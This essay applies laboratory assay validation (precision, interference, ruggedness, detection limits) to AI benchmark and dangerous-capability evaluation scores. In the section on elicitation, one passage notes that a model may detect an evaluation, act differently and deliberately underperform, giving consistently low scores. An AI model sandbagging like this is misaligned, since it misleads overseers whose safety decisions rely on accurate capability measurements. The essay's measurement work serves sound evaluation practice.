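# Analytical validation applied to AI evaluation scores: precision, interference, linearity and limits of detection

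## What does a laboratory prove about an assay before using it, and what would that mean for an AI test?

Analytical validation is the set of experiments a laboratory runs to show that a test measures what its maker claims, and with how much error, before anyone asks whether the result is useful. The practice comes from analytical chemistry and laboratory medicine, where the test is usually an assay, a procedure that measures how much of a substance a sample contains. Before doctors rely on an assay for a protein in blood, its maker determines how much repeated readings vary, which drugs distort them, over what range of concentrations they are accurate, and how little of the protein the assay can detect.

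AI developers depend on tests too. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that yields a score for a model. A dangerous-capability evaluation scores a model on abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and a developer may hold back the model or add safeguards because of the result. People treat both kinds of score as measurements. Comparing them with assay results is a way to ask what error figures they would need and how anyone could obtain those figures.

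### One assay and its studies

*Analytical validation of an ultrasensitive multiplexed immunoassay for blood-based biomarkers*, a preprint by Demos, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), is a recent example of the laboratory practice. It covers a kit that measures three proteins that damaged nerve tissue releases into the blood: GFAP, neurofilament light (NF-L) and tau. The team had in mind newborns whose brains had lacked oxygen around birth. Antibodies on a plate capture the protein, a label makes the captured protein give off light, and an instrument measures the light. Every plate also carries eight samples of known concentration, which software uses to convert the light readings into picograms of protein per millilitre (pg/mL).

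The validation consisted of these studies:

- For precision, three laboratories each ran 20 plates with each of three separately manufactured batches of reagents, called lots, and took two readings per sample on each plate. That makes 360 readings of every sample. The overall spread (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) came to 17.9% for GFAP, 19.4% for NF-L and 16.8% for tau.
- For linearity, the team added protein to serum and plasma, diluted the mixture in steps down to 1/256 and checked that the readings fell in proportion. They stayed within 20% of a straight line.
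- For spike recovery, the team added known amounts of protein and calculated what share of the addition the assay reported back. The averages lay between 95% and 97%, but single results for NF-L ran from 38.5% to 134.4%.
- For interference, the team added 15 common drugs and laboratory substances at three times their clinically relevant concentration. Only erythropoietin, a hormone that raises red-cell counts, made a clear difference: it nearly doubled the tau reading in samples that held little tau.
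- For the ends of the range, the team established the lowest concentration that the assay can detect and the span over which it can give a trustworthy number, which for GFAP is 2.3 to 4,230 pg/mL.
- For stability, the team re-measured control samples with kits up to 24 months old, and froze and thawed blood samples up to five times.
- Because the kit's standard protocol was too slow for newborn care, the team also measured 62 plasma samples with both the standard protocol and a shortened one. All but one agreed within 20% for all three proteins.

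Twelve of the 18 authors work for the company that sells the kit, so an outside laboratory would want to check the figures. No international reference material exists for any of the three proteins, so Demos and colleagues could show only that the readings agree with one another and with the company's own purified protein. The study still shows how large the known errors are and at what concentrations they occur. The concentrations that suggest brain injury are well above those at which the readings become erratic, which matters more to a user than the average error does.

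None of these studies shows that a doctor can learn anything about a newborn's brain from GFAP. That would take evidence of clinical validity, which means that the result tracks the disease. Clinical utility is a separate question of whether patients fare better because someone ran the test. A laboratory could measure a protein very accurately even if the protein had nothing to do with brain injury. Clinical studies do, however, depend on good measurement. If two hospitals get very different readings from the same blood, a study that pools their data may miss a real link, and Demos and colleagues count poor assays among the reasons why findings on new neurological markers so often fail to reproduce. For an AI test, the analytical question is whether a score for, say, finding software flaws would be the same next week and depends on that ability rather than on something else. Clinical validity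 corresponds to whether high-scoring models lead to more real break-ins, and clinical utility to whether testing the models prevents any.

### Measurand, error and precision

Metrology is the science of measurement, and its standard definitions come from the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains. In the third edition, JCGM (2012) defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", and adds that specifying one requires describing the thing that carries the quantity and the state it is in. The committee calls it an error to use the name of a substance for the measurand. In a test for GFAP, the measurand is the concentration of GFAP in a particular serum sample, while GFAP itself is the analyte, the substance of interest. By the same rule, the measurand in an AI test could be the share of a given set of 80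 break-in tasks that a given model completes with given tools and a given number of attempts, but not "cyber capability".

A measured value differs from the true one for two kinds of reason, and a simple sum keeps them apart:

measured value = true value + systematic error + random error

Random error varies unpredictably from one repeat to the next, while systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. A wrongly prepared calibration sample, for example, causes systematic error by shifting every reading on the plate in the same direction. A laboratory estimates the systematic error by comparing the average of many readings with a reference value, and this estimate is called the bias. Averaging more readings divides the random error by roughly the square root of their number but does not reduce the systematic error, so a test can repeatedly give almost the same wrong answer.

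Precision is the closeness of repeated readings to one another, and it has no single value, because it depends on what the laboratory allows to change between repeats. JCGM distinguish three levels:

- Repeatability is the precision with the same procedure, operators, instrument and place, over a short time.
- Intermediate precision keeps the procedure and the place but stretches over a longer period, in which operators, calibrations and instruments may change.
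- Reproducibility covers different places, operators and instruments.

For GFAP, the spread was 8.6% within one plate run, 14.1% within one laboratory over many runs and all three reagent lots (for a smaller set of control samples), and 17.9% across the three laboratories. A laboratory that tested its precision on a single plate would have seen about half of the spread that a hospital elsewhere should expect. Demos and colleagues also split the total by source. Besides the 8.6% within a run, they found 11.7% from run to run, 8.5% between laboratories and 4.4% between lots. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so these four make about 17.4%, close to the reported 17.9%. Lots contribute so little to this total that the kit's maker would gain almost nothing by making them still more alike.

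For a language model, repeatability is the spread in scores when the same staff run the same model on the same tasks several times in one afternoon. Intermediate precision would also include a colleague's run a month later, after a software update. Reproducibility would require another organisation to run the test.

### The guidelines

Laboratories base these studies on published guidance. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes a series of evaluation protocols for medical tests, and Demos and colleagues followed five of them: EP05 for precision, EP06 for linearity, EP07 for interference, EP17 for detection limits and EP25 for the stability of reagents. ICH Q2(R2), from a council of drug regulators and manufacturers, governs the procedures manufacturers use to test medicines before release and during their shelf life. ISO 5725 supplies the statistics of trueness and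 precision for measurement methods of any kind, and JCGM refer to it for the calculations behind repeatability, intermediate precision and reproducibility.

In *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories*, a review for medical laboratories, Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry (2021) explain that under the guidelines the manufacturer validates a method, while each laboratory that buys it only verifies that it performs as promised on its own premises. For precision, this can take as few as three readings a day for five days, which the laboratory then compares with the manufacturer's claim. They also describe a limit on total error, random and systematic together, which US rules set for many tests with medical needs in mind. A laboratory should modify or reject a method that could exceed this limit. If AI testing copied this arrangement, the group that builds a benchmark would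 publish the benchmark's error figures, and every developer or institute that runs it would do a short check on its own equipment. Someone would first have to decide how much error is acceptable for the decisions that depend on the score.

### From the laboratory to the AI evaluation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The harness is the software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and collects its outputs. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another language model, scores each output. A language model used as a grader is called a judge.

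| Laboratory | GFAP study | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Analyte | The protein GFAP | A capability, such as finding flaws in software |
| Measurand | Concentration of GFAP in one serum sample | Share of stated tasks that a model completes under stated conditions |
| Specimen | Serum or plasma | The model together with its elicitation |
| Reagent lot | One of three separately made batches | The version of the judge, or of other software behind the score |
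| Analyser | The plate reader | The harness and the servers that run the model |
| Operator | The technician at each site | The staff who set up and supervise the evaluation |
| Calibrator | Purified protein of known concentration | A reference model, whose capability is known independently of the test |
| Blank | Diluent without the protein | A model known to lack the capability |

The tasks are part of the procedure and are roughly equivalent to the antibodies, since they determine what the test responds to. The rows on reagents, analysers and operators apply fairly well to AI tests, because each describes something an evaluator can vary while keeping the model the same, to see how the score changes. The rows on the analyte and the specimen are looser analogies.

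One difficulty is that a capability has no agreed unit. JCGM define a unit as a quantity, adopted by convention, that lets people express any other quantity of the same kind as a ratio to it. A sample at 200 pg/mL holds twice as much GFAP per millilitre as a sample at 100 pg/mL. A model that completes 60 tasks out of 100 has completed twice as many as a model that completes 30, but this ratio compares task counts and would change with a harder set of tasks. A test score may be more like the Rockwell hardness of metals, which JCGM's vocabulary lists as an ordinal quantity. A fixed procedure puts the metals in order, and only empirical relations connect the result to other quantities.

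The coefficient of variation, the percentage spread in all the GFAP figures above, divides by the mean, so it requires a scale with a meaningful zero. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, gives an example of a scale without one. Two groups of people had rated the clarity of computer-written football reports from 1 to 7, and the coefficient for the two average ratings was 11.0. Relabelling the scale as 0 to 6 raised it to 13.2, although no rating had changed. GFAP also lacks an international reference material, but the kit's makers could dilute their own protein to exactly half its strength and know what the right reading was. AI testers can't do the same, because nobody knows how to halve a capability.

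Elicitation raises a different problem, because the capability a model displays depends on what testers do to draw it out, whereas the protein is in the tube before the assay begins. Testers can define the measurand narrowly, as performance with these prompts, these tools and this many attempts. That makes the score well defined, but a safety decision may depend on what a more determined user could get from the model. If they instead define it as the best performance that any elicitation would bring out, every score is only a lower bound, and they don't know how far below the best performance it falls. JCGM call part of this problem definitional uncertainty, which arises because a definition contains only so much detail, and which no improvement to the instrument can remove. In their example of a steel rod, if the measurand is the length at 20 °C and the workshop is at 23 °C, the technician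 applies a correction, because the expansion of steel with heat is well known. No comparable law converts a score under weak elicitation into a score under strong elicitation.

The specimen may also react to the test. A mild form of this occurs in physical measurement. JCGM notes that a voltmeter can lower the voltage of the battery it is connected to, and the engineer calculates the undisturbed voltage from the internal resistances of the two. That disturbance follows a known rule and does not depend on what the reading is for. A language model, however, reads the test, and if the text looks like an evaluation, the model may respond differently than it would in ordinary use, and may even fail on purpose. Repeating the test helps little, because a reaction that recurs in every run is a systematic error. If the model underperformed each time, the scores would agree closely and all be too low.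 Because serum does not respond to the purpose of an assay, the standard laboratory studies include no procedure for this kind of reaction, and how often it happens in language models is an empirical question.

### Earlier attempts at the transfer

Belz, a language-processing researcher, made the most direct attempt to apply the laboratory concept of precision to AI scores. Researchers in her field had used "reproducibility" in several incompatible senses because they assumed that the general scientific definitions did not fit computing. She tested that assumption by applying the VIM definitions unchanged. Repeatability is the precision of a set of scores for the same system and the same measurand under identical conditions. Reproducibility is calculated the same way when at least one condition differs. She groups the conditions by whether they concern the object (the system's code and random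 seed, for instance), the measurement method (how someone implemented the scoring formula) or the procedure (the test set and the computing environment).

She compared two cases to show that the scheme treats physical and computational measurements alike. The first was an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings of it ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams, mostly because conservators had cleaned off dirt and corrosion in 1991. The second was a program that grades essays by language learners. Five teams had published eight scores for it, ranging from 0.680 to 0.732 on a scale with a maximum of 1. With a correction for small samples, the coefficient of variation was 2.6% for the ring and 3.8% for the program. One team ran the original code with the original seed in two computing environments and got 0.680 in one and 0.722 in the other, a difference large enough that the field would often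 treat it as progress.

Belz's comparison was retrospective, and nobody had first measured the program's repeatability, so the 3.8% combines ordinary scatter with the effects of everything that differed between the teams. She recommends measuring repeatability before varying anything, as assay makers do. Her framework covers only precision, not interference, blanks or the limits of the range, and her examples predate current language models.

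JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) reports that the committee's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded that metrologists and the AI community need terminology they both recognise. It also records the decision to put a fourth edition of the VIM to a vote. The draft gives more space to nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as blood group. A bare verdict of "capable" or "not capable" may be better classed as a nominal property than as a quantity.

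The parts of validation that Belz left out seem to have been used even less. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, examine language models that serve as judges and discuss two older disciplines: the study of detection limits in chemistry, and the gauge study in manufacturing, which separates the variation of an instrument and its operators from real differences between the parts they measure. Both require people to measure the noise before setting a threshold. In their literature search, Zhu and Zhang found nobody who had done this for a language model evaluation gate, meaning a pass mark that decides whether something goes ahead. They had not done it themselves when they set the pass marks for the judges in their own study, and the judges did not meet them. Their search could have missed work that uses other words for the same idea. Their claim is also narrow,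 because they cite several earlier papers that treat benchmarks and judges as measuring instruments, but those papers are mainly about whether a test captures the intended concept and how much uncertainty to report once the scores are in.

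## How much does a score change when the same test is run again?

Laboratories usually measure how much an assay's readings vary by following EP05, the CLSI protocol for precision. Staff test the same sample on 20 days, in two runs a day, with two readings in each run, which makes 80 readings. A run is one batch of samples on the analyser, and the day's two runs are at least two hours apart. Staff repeat this for samples at several concentrations, because readings can vary much more near the bottom of an assay's range than in the middle.

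Statisticians call the design nested, since each reading belongs to one run and each run to one day. The model behind it is a sum:

reading = overall mean + day effect + run effect + residual

The last three terms vary at random, each with its own variance (the square of its standard deviation, SD). Two readings from the same run share their day and run effects, so they differ only in the residual. The residual variance gives the repeatability. Adding the run and day variances to it gives the intermediate precision, the spread to expect when testing on an arbitrary day. Eighty readings from one afternoon would give a precise estimate of repeatability but no information about variation between days.

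### A worked example

For an AI evaluation, a run is one complete pass of a model through all the tasks. Suppose a team runs a model three times a day for five days. The team calculates two mean squares, which summarise the spread between days and the spread within days. Say they are 9 and 3, in squared percentage points. Then:

day variance = (mean square between days − mean square within days) / runs per day = (9 − 3) / 3 = 2

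The subtraction is necessary because daily averages would differ a little even if the day made no difference. In this example, runs on the same day have a variance of 3, so averages of three runs would have a variance of 1 from run-to-run variation alone. The daily averages have a variance of 3, and the remaining 2 is the variance due to the day. The repeatability SD is √3, or 1.7 points, and the intermediate-precision SD is √(3 + 2), or 2.2 points. Two single runs of the same model on different days would differ by more than 6 points about one time in twenty.

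The team can also use the split to decide how to schedule its runs. Unlimited runs on a single day would still leave an error of √2, or 1.4 points, because they all share that day's effect. Three runs, each on a different day, would reduce the error to 1.3 points.

But fifteen runs are too few for precise estimates, which is why EP05 specifies 20 days. The ratio of the two mean squares is 3, and it would have to exceed about 3.5 to reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that the day makes no difference. The 95% interval for the repeatability SD is 1.2 to 3.0 points.

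### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

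Even when a model is set to always pick the most probable token, it often gives different answers to the same prompt. A provider's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Standard software adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and because computers round numbers, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that token.

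Zhu and Zhang tested this on their own server, using software designed to make results independent of batch size. They asked a judge to rank the same sets of candidate answers repeatedly. Excluding malformed replies, repeated rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, and 89.3% of the time when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. The software therefore reduced the variation without removing it. Zhu and Zhang tried only one model on one set-up, and they don't claim that batching explains the variation on commercial servers.

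Grading can also change a score between runs. A program that compares answers with a key gives the same verdict each time, but a language model used as a judge may not. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports on such a judge, which assessed database code that a model had converted from one system to another. At temperature 0, the judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items.

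Scores for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, also vary with the agents' surroundings. A website may respond differently, or a slow server may push the agent past a time limit. Sometimes the infrastructure fails, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count the attempt. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) ran 21 models five times each through three agent benchmarks and counted every infrastructure failure as a failed task, because dropping such attempts can inflate the score. Under that rule, the score measures the performance of the model and its infrastructure together. A score that leaves those attempts out measures something closer to the performance of the model alone, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

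### Repeated runs of agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is probably the largest repeat-run study of a single benchmark so far. It used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which automated tests check whether the agent's repair works. The study ran three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, for a total of 12 configurations. Each configuration ran on the full benchmark ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories, or records of single attempts.

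The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. For example, one model averaged 23.9%, but its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Most published scores of this kind come from a single run, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be due to chance alone.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. In one configuration the SD rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, although with ten runs at each setting that increase could be chance. More importantly, temperature 0 cut one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who chooses it for precision may be measuring a different and weaker capability.

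Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two attempts at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The model went on to search a single file in the first attempt and a whole directory in the second, and only the second attempt succeeded. The team expects longer tasks to give more variable results for this reason, which is plausible, but they tested only one benchmark.

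A total score can stay fairly steady even when the results on many individual tasks change between runs. One configuration solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so about 37% had mixed results. This variation is especially important when testing for a dangerous capability, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

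The number of runs needed to detect a real difference between two agents follows from a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, it is:

runs per agent ≈ 15.7 × (SD between runs / difference to detect)²

With the median SD of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes two runs per agent, a difference of 2 points takes nine, and a difference of 1 point takes 36. The formula assumes that the SD includes all the variation between runs. If the team tests one agent on Monday and the other on Thursday, a day effect would add to the apparent difference, and the ten-run SDs do not measure day-to-day variation separately.

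These SDs should not be carried over to other tests without some thought. If tasks succeed or fail independently, a task with success probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the variation, which is zero for tasks the model always or never solves. The largest SD possible for a given average score is therefore:

maximum SD = √(average score × (1 − average score) / number of tasks)

For 500 tasks and an average score of 31.4%, the SD between runs can be at most 2.1 points. The observed SD was 1.0 points because the model solved many tasks nearly always or nearly never. For a model that solves 95% of the tasks on average, the SD can be at most 1 point. The SD can be much larger on benchmarks with few tasks.

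LiveMCPBench tests how well agents use software tools and has 95 tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of the same set-up, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, a mean of 69.4% and an SD of 5.4 points. This range of 18.9 points is much wider than the 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-Bench-Verified, partly because ranges tend to widen with more runs. Ten runs typically span about 3.1 SDs, and 23 runs about 3.9. Much of the remaining difference is due to LiveMCPBench having fewer tasks.

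Even so, the SD of 5.4 points is above the maximum of 4.7 that the formula gives for 95 independent tasks. Many task scores may have moved up or down together within a run, but 23 runs give an SD only to within about 15%, so the excess could also be chance. The grader is one possible cause. For every task, the default software has a language model write new marking criteria and a judge apply them, so the same answer can be marked against different criteria in different runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their figures mix this with variation in the agent. Separating the two would require grading one stored set of trajectories repeatedly. An independent repeat would be useful because two of the four authors work for a company and the paper introduces a rival benchmark.

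### Replays of identical requests

Zhu and Zhang's main experiments come closer to a laboratory precision study, because they involve no agent or environment. The researchers sent 100 requests, each asking a judge to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem, and sent exactly the same requests again the next day. The rankings matched in 78 cases, below the pass mark of 99 they had set.

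They first suspected that the provider had changed something overnight. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days, at least two hours apart, and compared every pair of the ten resulting sets. The median agreement was 0.805 for two sets from the same day and 0.800 for sets from different days. In EP05 terms, nearly all the variation was within-day. A second round over five days gave almost the same result (0.815 and 0.810), but agreement within a single day ranged from 0.780 to 0.825. They found nothing in the records that would have identified the worst day in advance.

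Models from four different providers didn't give fully repeatable results either, with median same-day agreements of 0.74, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.88. One provider returned the same software version identifier throughout, yet its judge changed its ranking in about 12% of comparisons. Sending the same request to the same labelled version therefore doesn't guarantee the same result.

How bad this is depends on the statistic. The first 100 replays can be read in three ways:

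| What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The complete ranking of ten candidates | 0.78 |
| The candidate in first place | 0.95 |
| The order of each pair of candidates | 0.986 |

Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and one swap between neighbours is enough to make two complete rankings differ. Only 64 of 4,500 pairs came out in a different order. All three figures are correct, but a team that picks one after seeing the data can call the same judge unstable or almost perfect. The team would do better to choose the statistic in advance, based on how it will use the result. If only the winner matters, the relevant figure is 0.95.

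Zhu and Zhang say their case was particularly hard because their problems also left the judge with many near-ties to rank. Judges that compare clearly different answers should do better. Averaging also helps; in a simulation based on the measured variation, combining five rankings into one raised exact agreement from about 0.80 to 0.98.

### When the choice of tasks counts as error

All these experiments kept the tasks fixed. Whether the choice of tasks should count as a source of error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two measurands in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of tasks, so the choice of tasks contributes no error. Generalized accuracy is its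 performance on all potential tasks similar to those in the set. The choice of tasks is then a source of error, because another team could have written a different set of equally good tasks and obtained a different score.

The agent that averaged 31.4% on SWE-Bench-Verified had an SD between runs of 1.0 point, so averaging ten runs reduces the error in its benchmark accuracy to 0.3 points. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, a single run has an error of about 2.1 points, and averaging ten runs still leaves about 1.8. The remaining error comes from having only 500 tasks. This calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of similar ones. It probably understates the error, because tasks from the same software project are likely to resemble one another.

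Keller and colleagues used statistical models to separate these sources for 22 language models on three benchmarks. They argue that some common ways of computing benchmark results give invalid uncertainty estimates. Many published error bars cover only repeated runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the example of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. On its leaderboard, the published intervals separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16. The published intervals therefore make the ranking look firmer than it is, although overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal. Messing advises readers to treat intervals from reruns alone as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

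A developer running a dangerous-capability test usually needs to decide based on whether a model could, for example, break into networks in general, rather than only on the tasks in the test. The relevant measurand is therefore usually generalized accuracy, and repeating the same tasks many times cannot measure it.

### Splitting the variance between tasks and judges

Messing extends the laboratory's nested model to whole evaluations. The variance of the average score is a sum in which each source has its own divisor. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is:

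variance of the average = task variance / tasks + prompt variance / prompts + judge variance / judges + task-by-judge variance / (tasks × judges) + repeat variance / (tasks × prompts × judges × repeats)

The task-by-judge term covers disagreements between judges about particular items. Repeats have the largest divisor, so their contribution quickly becomes small.

Messing's examples include AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which judges decide whether a model's response is acceptable. With 141 items and three judges, differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance, disagreements about particular items made up another 16.7%, and repeats made up less than 0.5%. In MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions scored with an answer key instead of judges, differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2%. The most effective way to reduce the variance would therefore be to add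 judges to AILuminate and questions to MMLU. These percentages shouldn't be applied to other tests, since they depend on how many items and judges the study used, and three judges are very few for estimating how much judges differ. Messing is also a contractor for MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate and paid for the work.

A confidence interval based on one judge becomes less reliable as the data grow if it ignores the judge term. Messing showed this by having judges score pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on, using several prompts. A 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt should contain the average over all judges and prompts 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons it did so only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around that one judge's scores.

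Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out what this implies for comparisons between models. A judge that is equally strict with every model does no harm there, because its strictness cancels out. The damage comes from the model-by-judge effect, which is a judge's tendency to favour the answers of particular models. If a judge gives one model 0.3 points more than other judges would, it will still do so on average after ten thousand tasks. The error variance in a comparison is:

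error variance = model-by-task variance / tasks + model-by-judge variance / judges + remaining variance / (tasks × judges)

(Repeated runs shrink part of the last term further.) With one judge and an unlimited number of tasks, the first and last terms vanish and the model-by-judge variance remains in full. Anand expresses the result as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models:

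highest reliability with one judge = model variance / (model variance + model-by-judge variance)

It is the same arithmetic as unlimited runs on a single day.

To estimate these variances, Anand collected 350,000 judgments from nine judges, which scored answers from 0 to 5, three times each. The answers came from 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Anand treats six of the judges, all current models, as the main panel. The other three, including a deliberately weak one, were added only to measure how much the choice of judge matters. By convention, a reliability of 0.8 counts as adequate.

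| Task set | Ceiling for one judge, from all nine | Ceiling for one judge, from the six current ones | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 tasks (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Anand's own selection | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

A single current judge can be good enough on three of the four sets if there are enough tasks, but on MT-Bench it falls just short however many tasks there are. Anand also compared 17 published improvements on MT-Bench with the smallest difference that one judge from the nine-judge panel could reliably detect, which was 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale at the benchmark's usual 80 tasks. All 17 improvements were smaller than that, with a median of 0.17. The papers used other judges and often another scale, so the comparison is a reason for caution about small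 differences and doesn't show that any particular claim is false.

The ceiling depends heavily on what the judge is asked. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, the ceiling rose to 0.986. That estimate is based on only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is above every ceiling in the table. However, comparing answers adds another problem, because the order in which the judge sees them can affect its choice.

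As with tasks, whether a judge's preferences count as error depends partly on how the measurand is defined. A team could define it as the score that one particular judge gives, which would remove the model-by-judge term from the error. The score would then be precise, but few people want to know only how one judge scores a model. If the decision depends on whether the answers are actually harmful, the judge's preferences are an error however the team defines the measurand.

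### A minimal precision study

Few evaluators publish even the basic figures. In Anand's sample of papers that compare systems with the help of a judge, about one in five states whether the authors ran the evaluation more than once, and fewer than half report any uncertainty. A small study would already be a large improvement. It could consist of these steps:

- The team writes down the measurand before it starts, including the number of attempts per task, whether the score should cover similar tasks outside the test, and whether infrastructure failures count as failures. It also fixes the agreement statistic.
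- It chooses at least two models, one of them with a score near the level at which a decision would change, because the spread depends on the score.
- It runs each model three times a day on five days with the settings it will use in practice, and keeps every run. Repeating only until two results agree would make the test look more precise than it is.
- It switches off response caching and checks that each reply is new. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first stored copies of earlier replies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.
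- If a judge does the grading, the team has it grade one stored set of outputs several times, and has at least two other judges grade the same set. This separates the variation of the judge from that of the model.

The report should give the score of every run, the repeatability and intermediate-precision SDs with their intervals, and the results for each task, so that others can calculate the error for similar tasks. It should also name the versions of the model, harness and judge. Deliberate changes to the settings and comparisons with other organisations need separate experiments.

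The main objection to repeat runs is that fifteen cost fifteen times as much as one. For an expensive agent evaluation, a team could repeat a random part of the tasks and estimate the spread of the full test from that. Independent variation on single tasks affects the score predictably less as tasks are added, but a day or server effect that moves all tasks together does not shrink, so the team would have to estimate the two separately. A pilot can also be very cheap. Zhu and Zhang put the price of the pilot that would have exposed their unreachable pass mark at 3 Chinese yuan, but they ran it only after almost 53,000 request attempts.

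## Which test settings change the score?

Repeated runs show how much a score varies when the settings stay the same. Another organisation running the same test will rarely use exactly the same settings, so laboratories also make small, deliberate changes to a procedure and check whether the result changes. They call this a ruggedness test, or in some guidelines a robustness test. According to the standards body ASTM's *Standard Practice for Conducting Ruggedness Tests* (2021), the purpose is to find the settings that strongly influence a measurement and estimate how closely a laboratory has to control them. ASTM recommends doing this before several laboratories compare results, to find any weaknesses in the written procedure first.

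### Seven settings in eight runs

The chemist and statistician W. J. Youden proposed changing several settings at once instead of one at a time. A 2002 European Commission decision (EUR-Lex, 2022) sets out his design for seven settings. If each setting has a usual value and one alternative, the design needs only eight of the 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations.

The table shows it applied to an agent evaluation. A plus marks the value in the written protocol, and a minus marks a modest change, such as a quarter less time or the previous version of the judge. The scores are invented.

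| Run | Prompt format | Temperature | Token budget | Time limit | Memory limit | Tool version | Judge version | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 58 |
| 2 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 47 |
| 3 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 48 |
| 4 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 46 |
| 5 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 49 |
| 6 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 48 |
| 7 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 57 |
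| 8 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 47 |

The effect of a setting is the mean of its four plus runs minus the mean of its four minus runs. For the time limit:

effect = mean of runs 1, 2, 7 and 8 − mean of runs 3, 4, 5 and 6 = 52.25 − 47.75 = 4.5 points

Within each group of four, each of the other settings has its usual value twice and its alternative twice, so the separate effects of those settings cancel. The same calculation gives 6.0 points for the token budget, 4.5 for the judge version and between −0.5 and 1.0 for the other four settings.

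Youden's design belongs to a family that the statisticians Plackett and Burman published in 1946. The number of runs in a Plackett-Burman design is a multiple of four, starting at eight, and the design can test up to one setting fewer than it has runs. The eight-run version is the same as Youden's, apart from the order of the rows and columns and which value gets the plus.

### What eight runs can detect

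Vander Heyden, Nijhuis and colleagues (2006), in *Guidance for Robustness/Ruggedness Tests in Method Validation*, give the error of each effect:

standard error of an effect = √(4 × SD² / number of runs)

If a single run has an SD of 2 points, an effect estimated from eight runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. Chance alone would produce an estimated effect larger than 2.8 points in either direction about one time in twenty, so the design will usually miss real effects below about 3 points. It has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4 points.

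With seven effects, the chance that at least one exceeds 2.8 points by luck alone is about 30%. Vander Heyden and colleagues describe a stricter limit that allows for this, which would be about 3.8 points here.

Changing one setting at a time would also take eight runs, one with the usual settings and seven with a single change. But each effect would be estimated from the difference between two single runs, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Reducing that to 1.4 would take 32 runs. Youden's design needs fewer because it uses every run to estimate every effect.

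The SD in the formula should be the intermediate-precision SD. Vander Heyden and Dejaegher (2006), in *Robustness Tests*, warn that using the repeatability SD instead makes harmless settings look important. A team that doesn't have an intermediate-precision SD can test its seven settings in a 12-run design and leave four columns empty. If interactions are small, the apparent effects of the empty columns are due to chance, and the team can use them to estimate the error.

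The Commission's decision, published on EUR-Lex, adds a check on all seven settings together. If the effects as a group are clearly larger than the method's ordinary variation would produce, the procedure is not rugged, even if no single effect stands out. This check could suit AI evaluations well, because two organisations' test settings often differ in many small ways at once.

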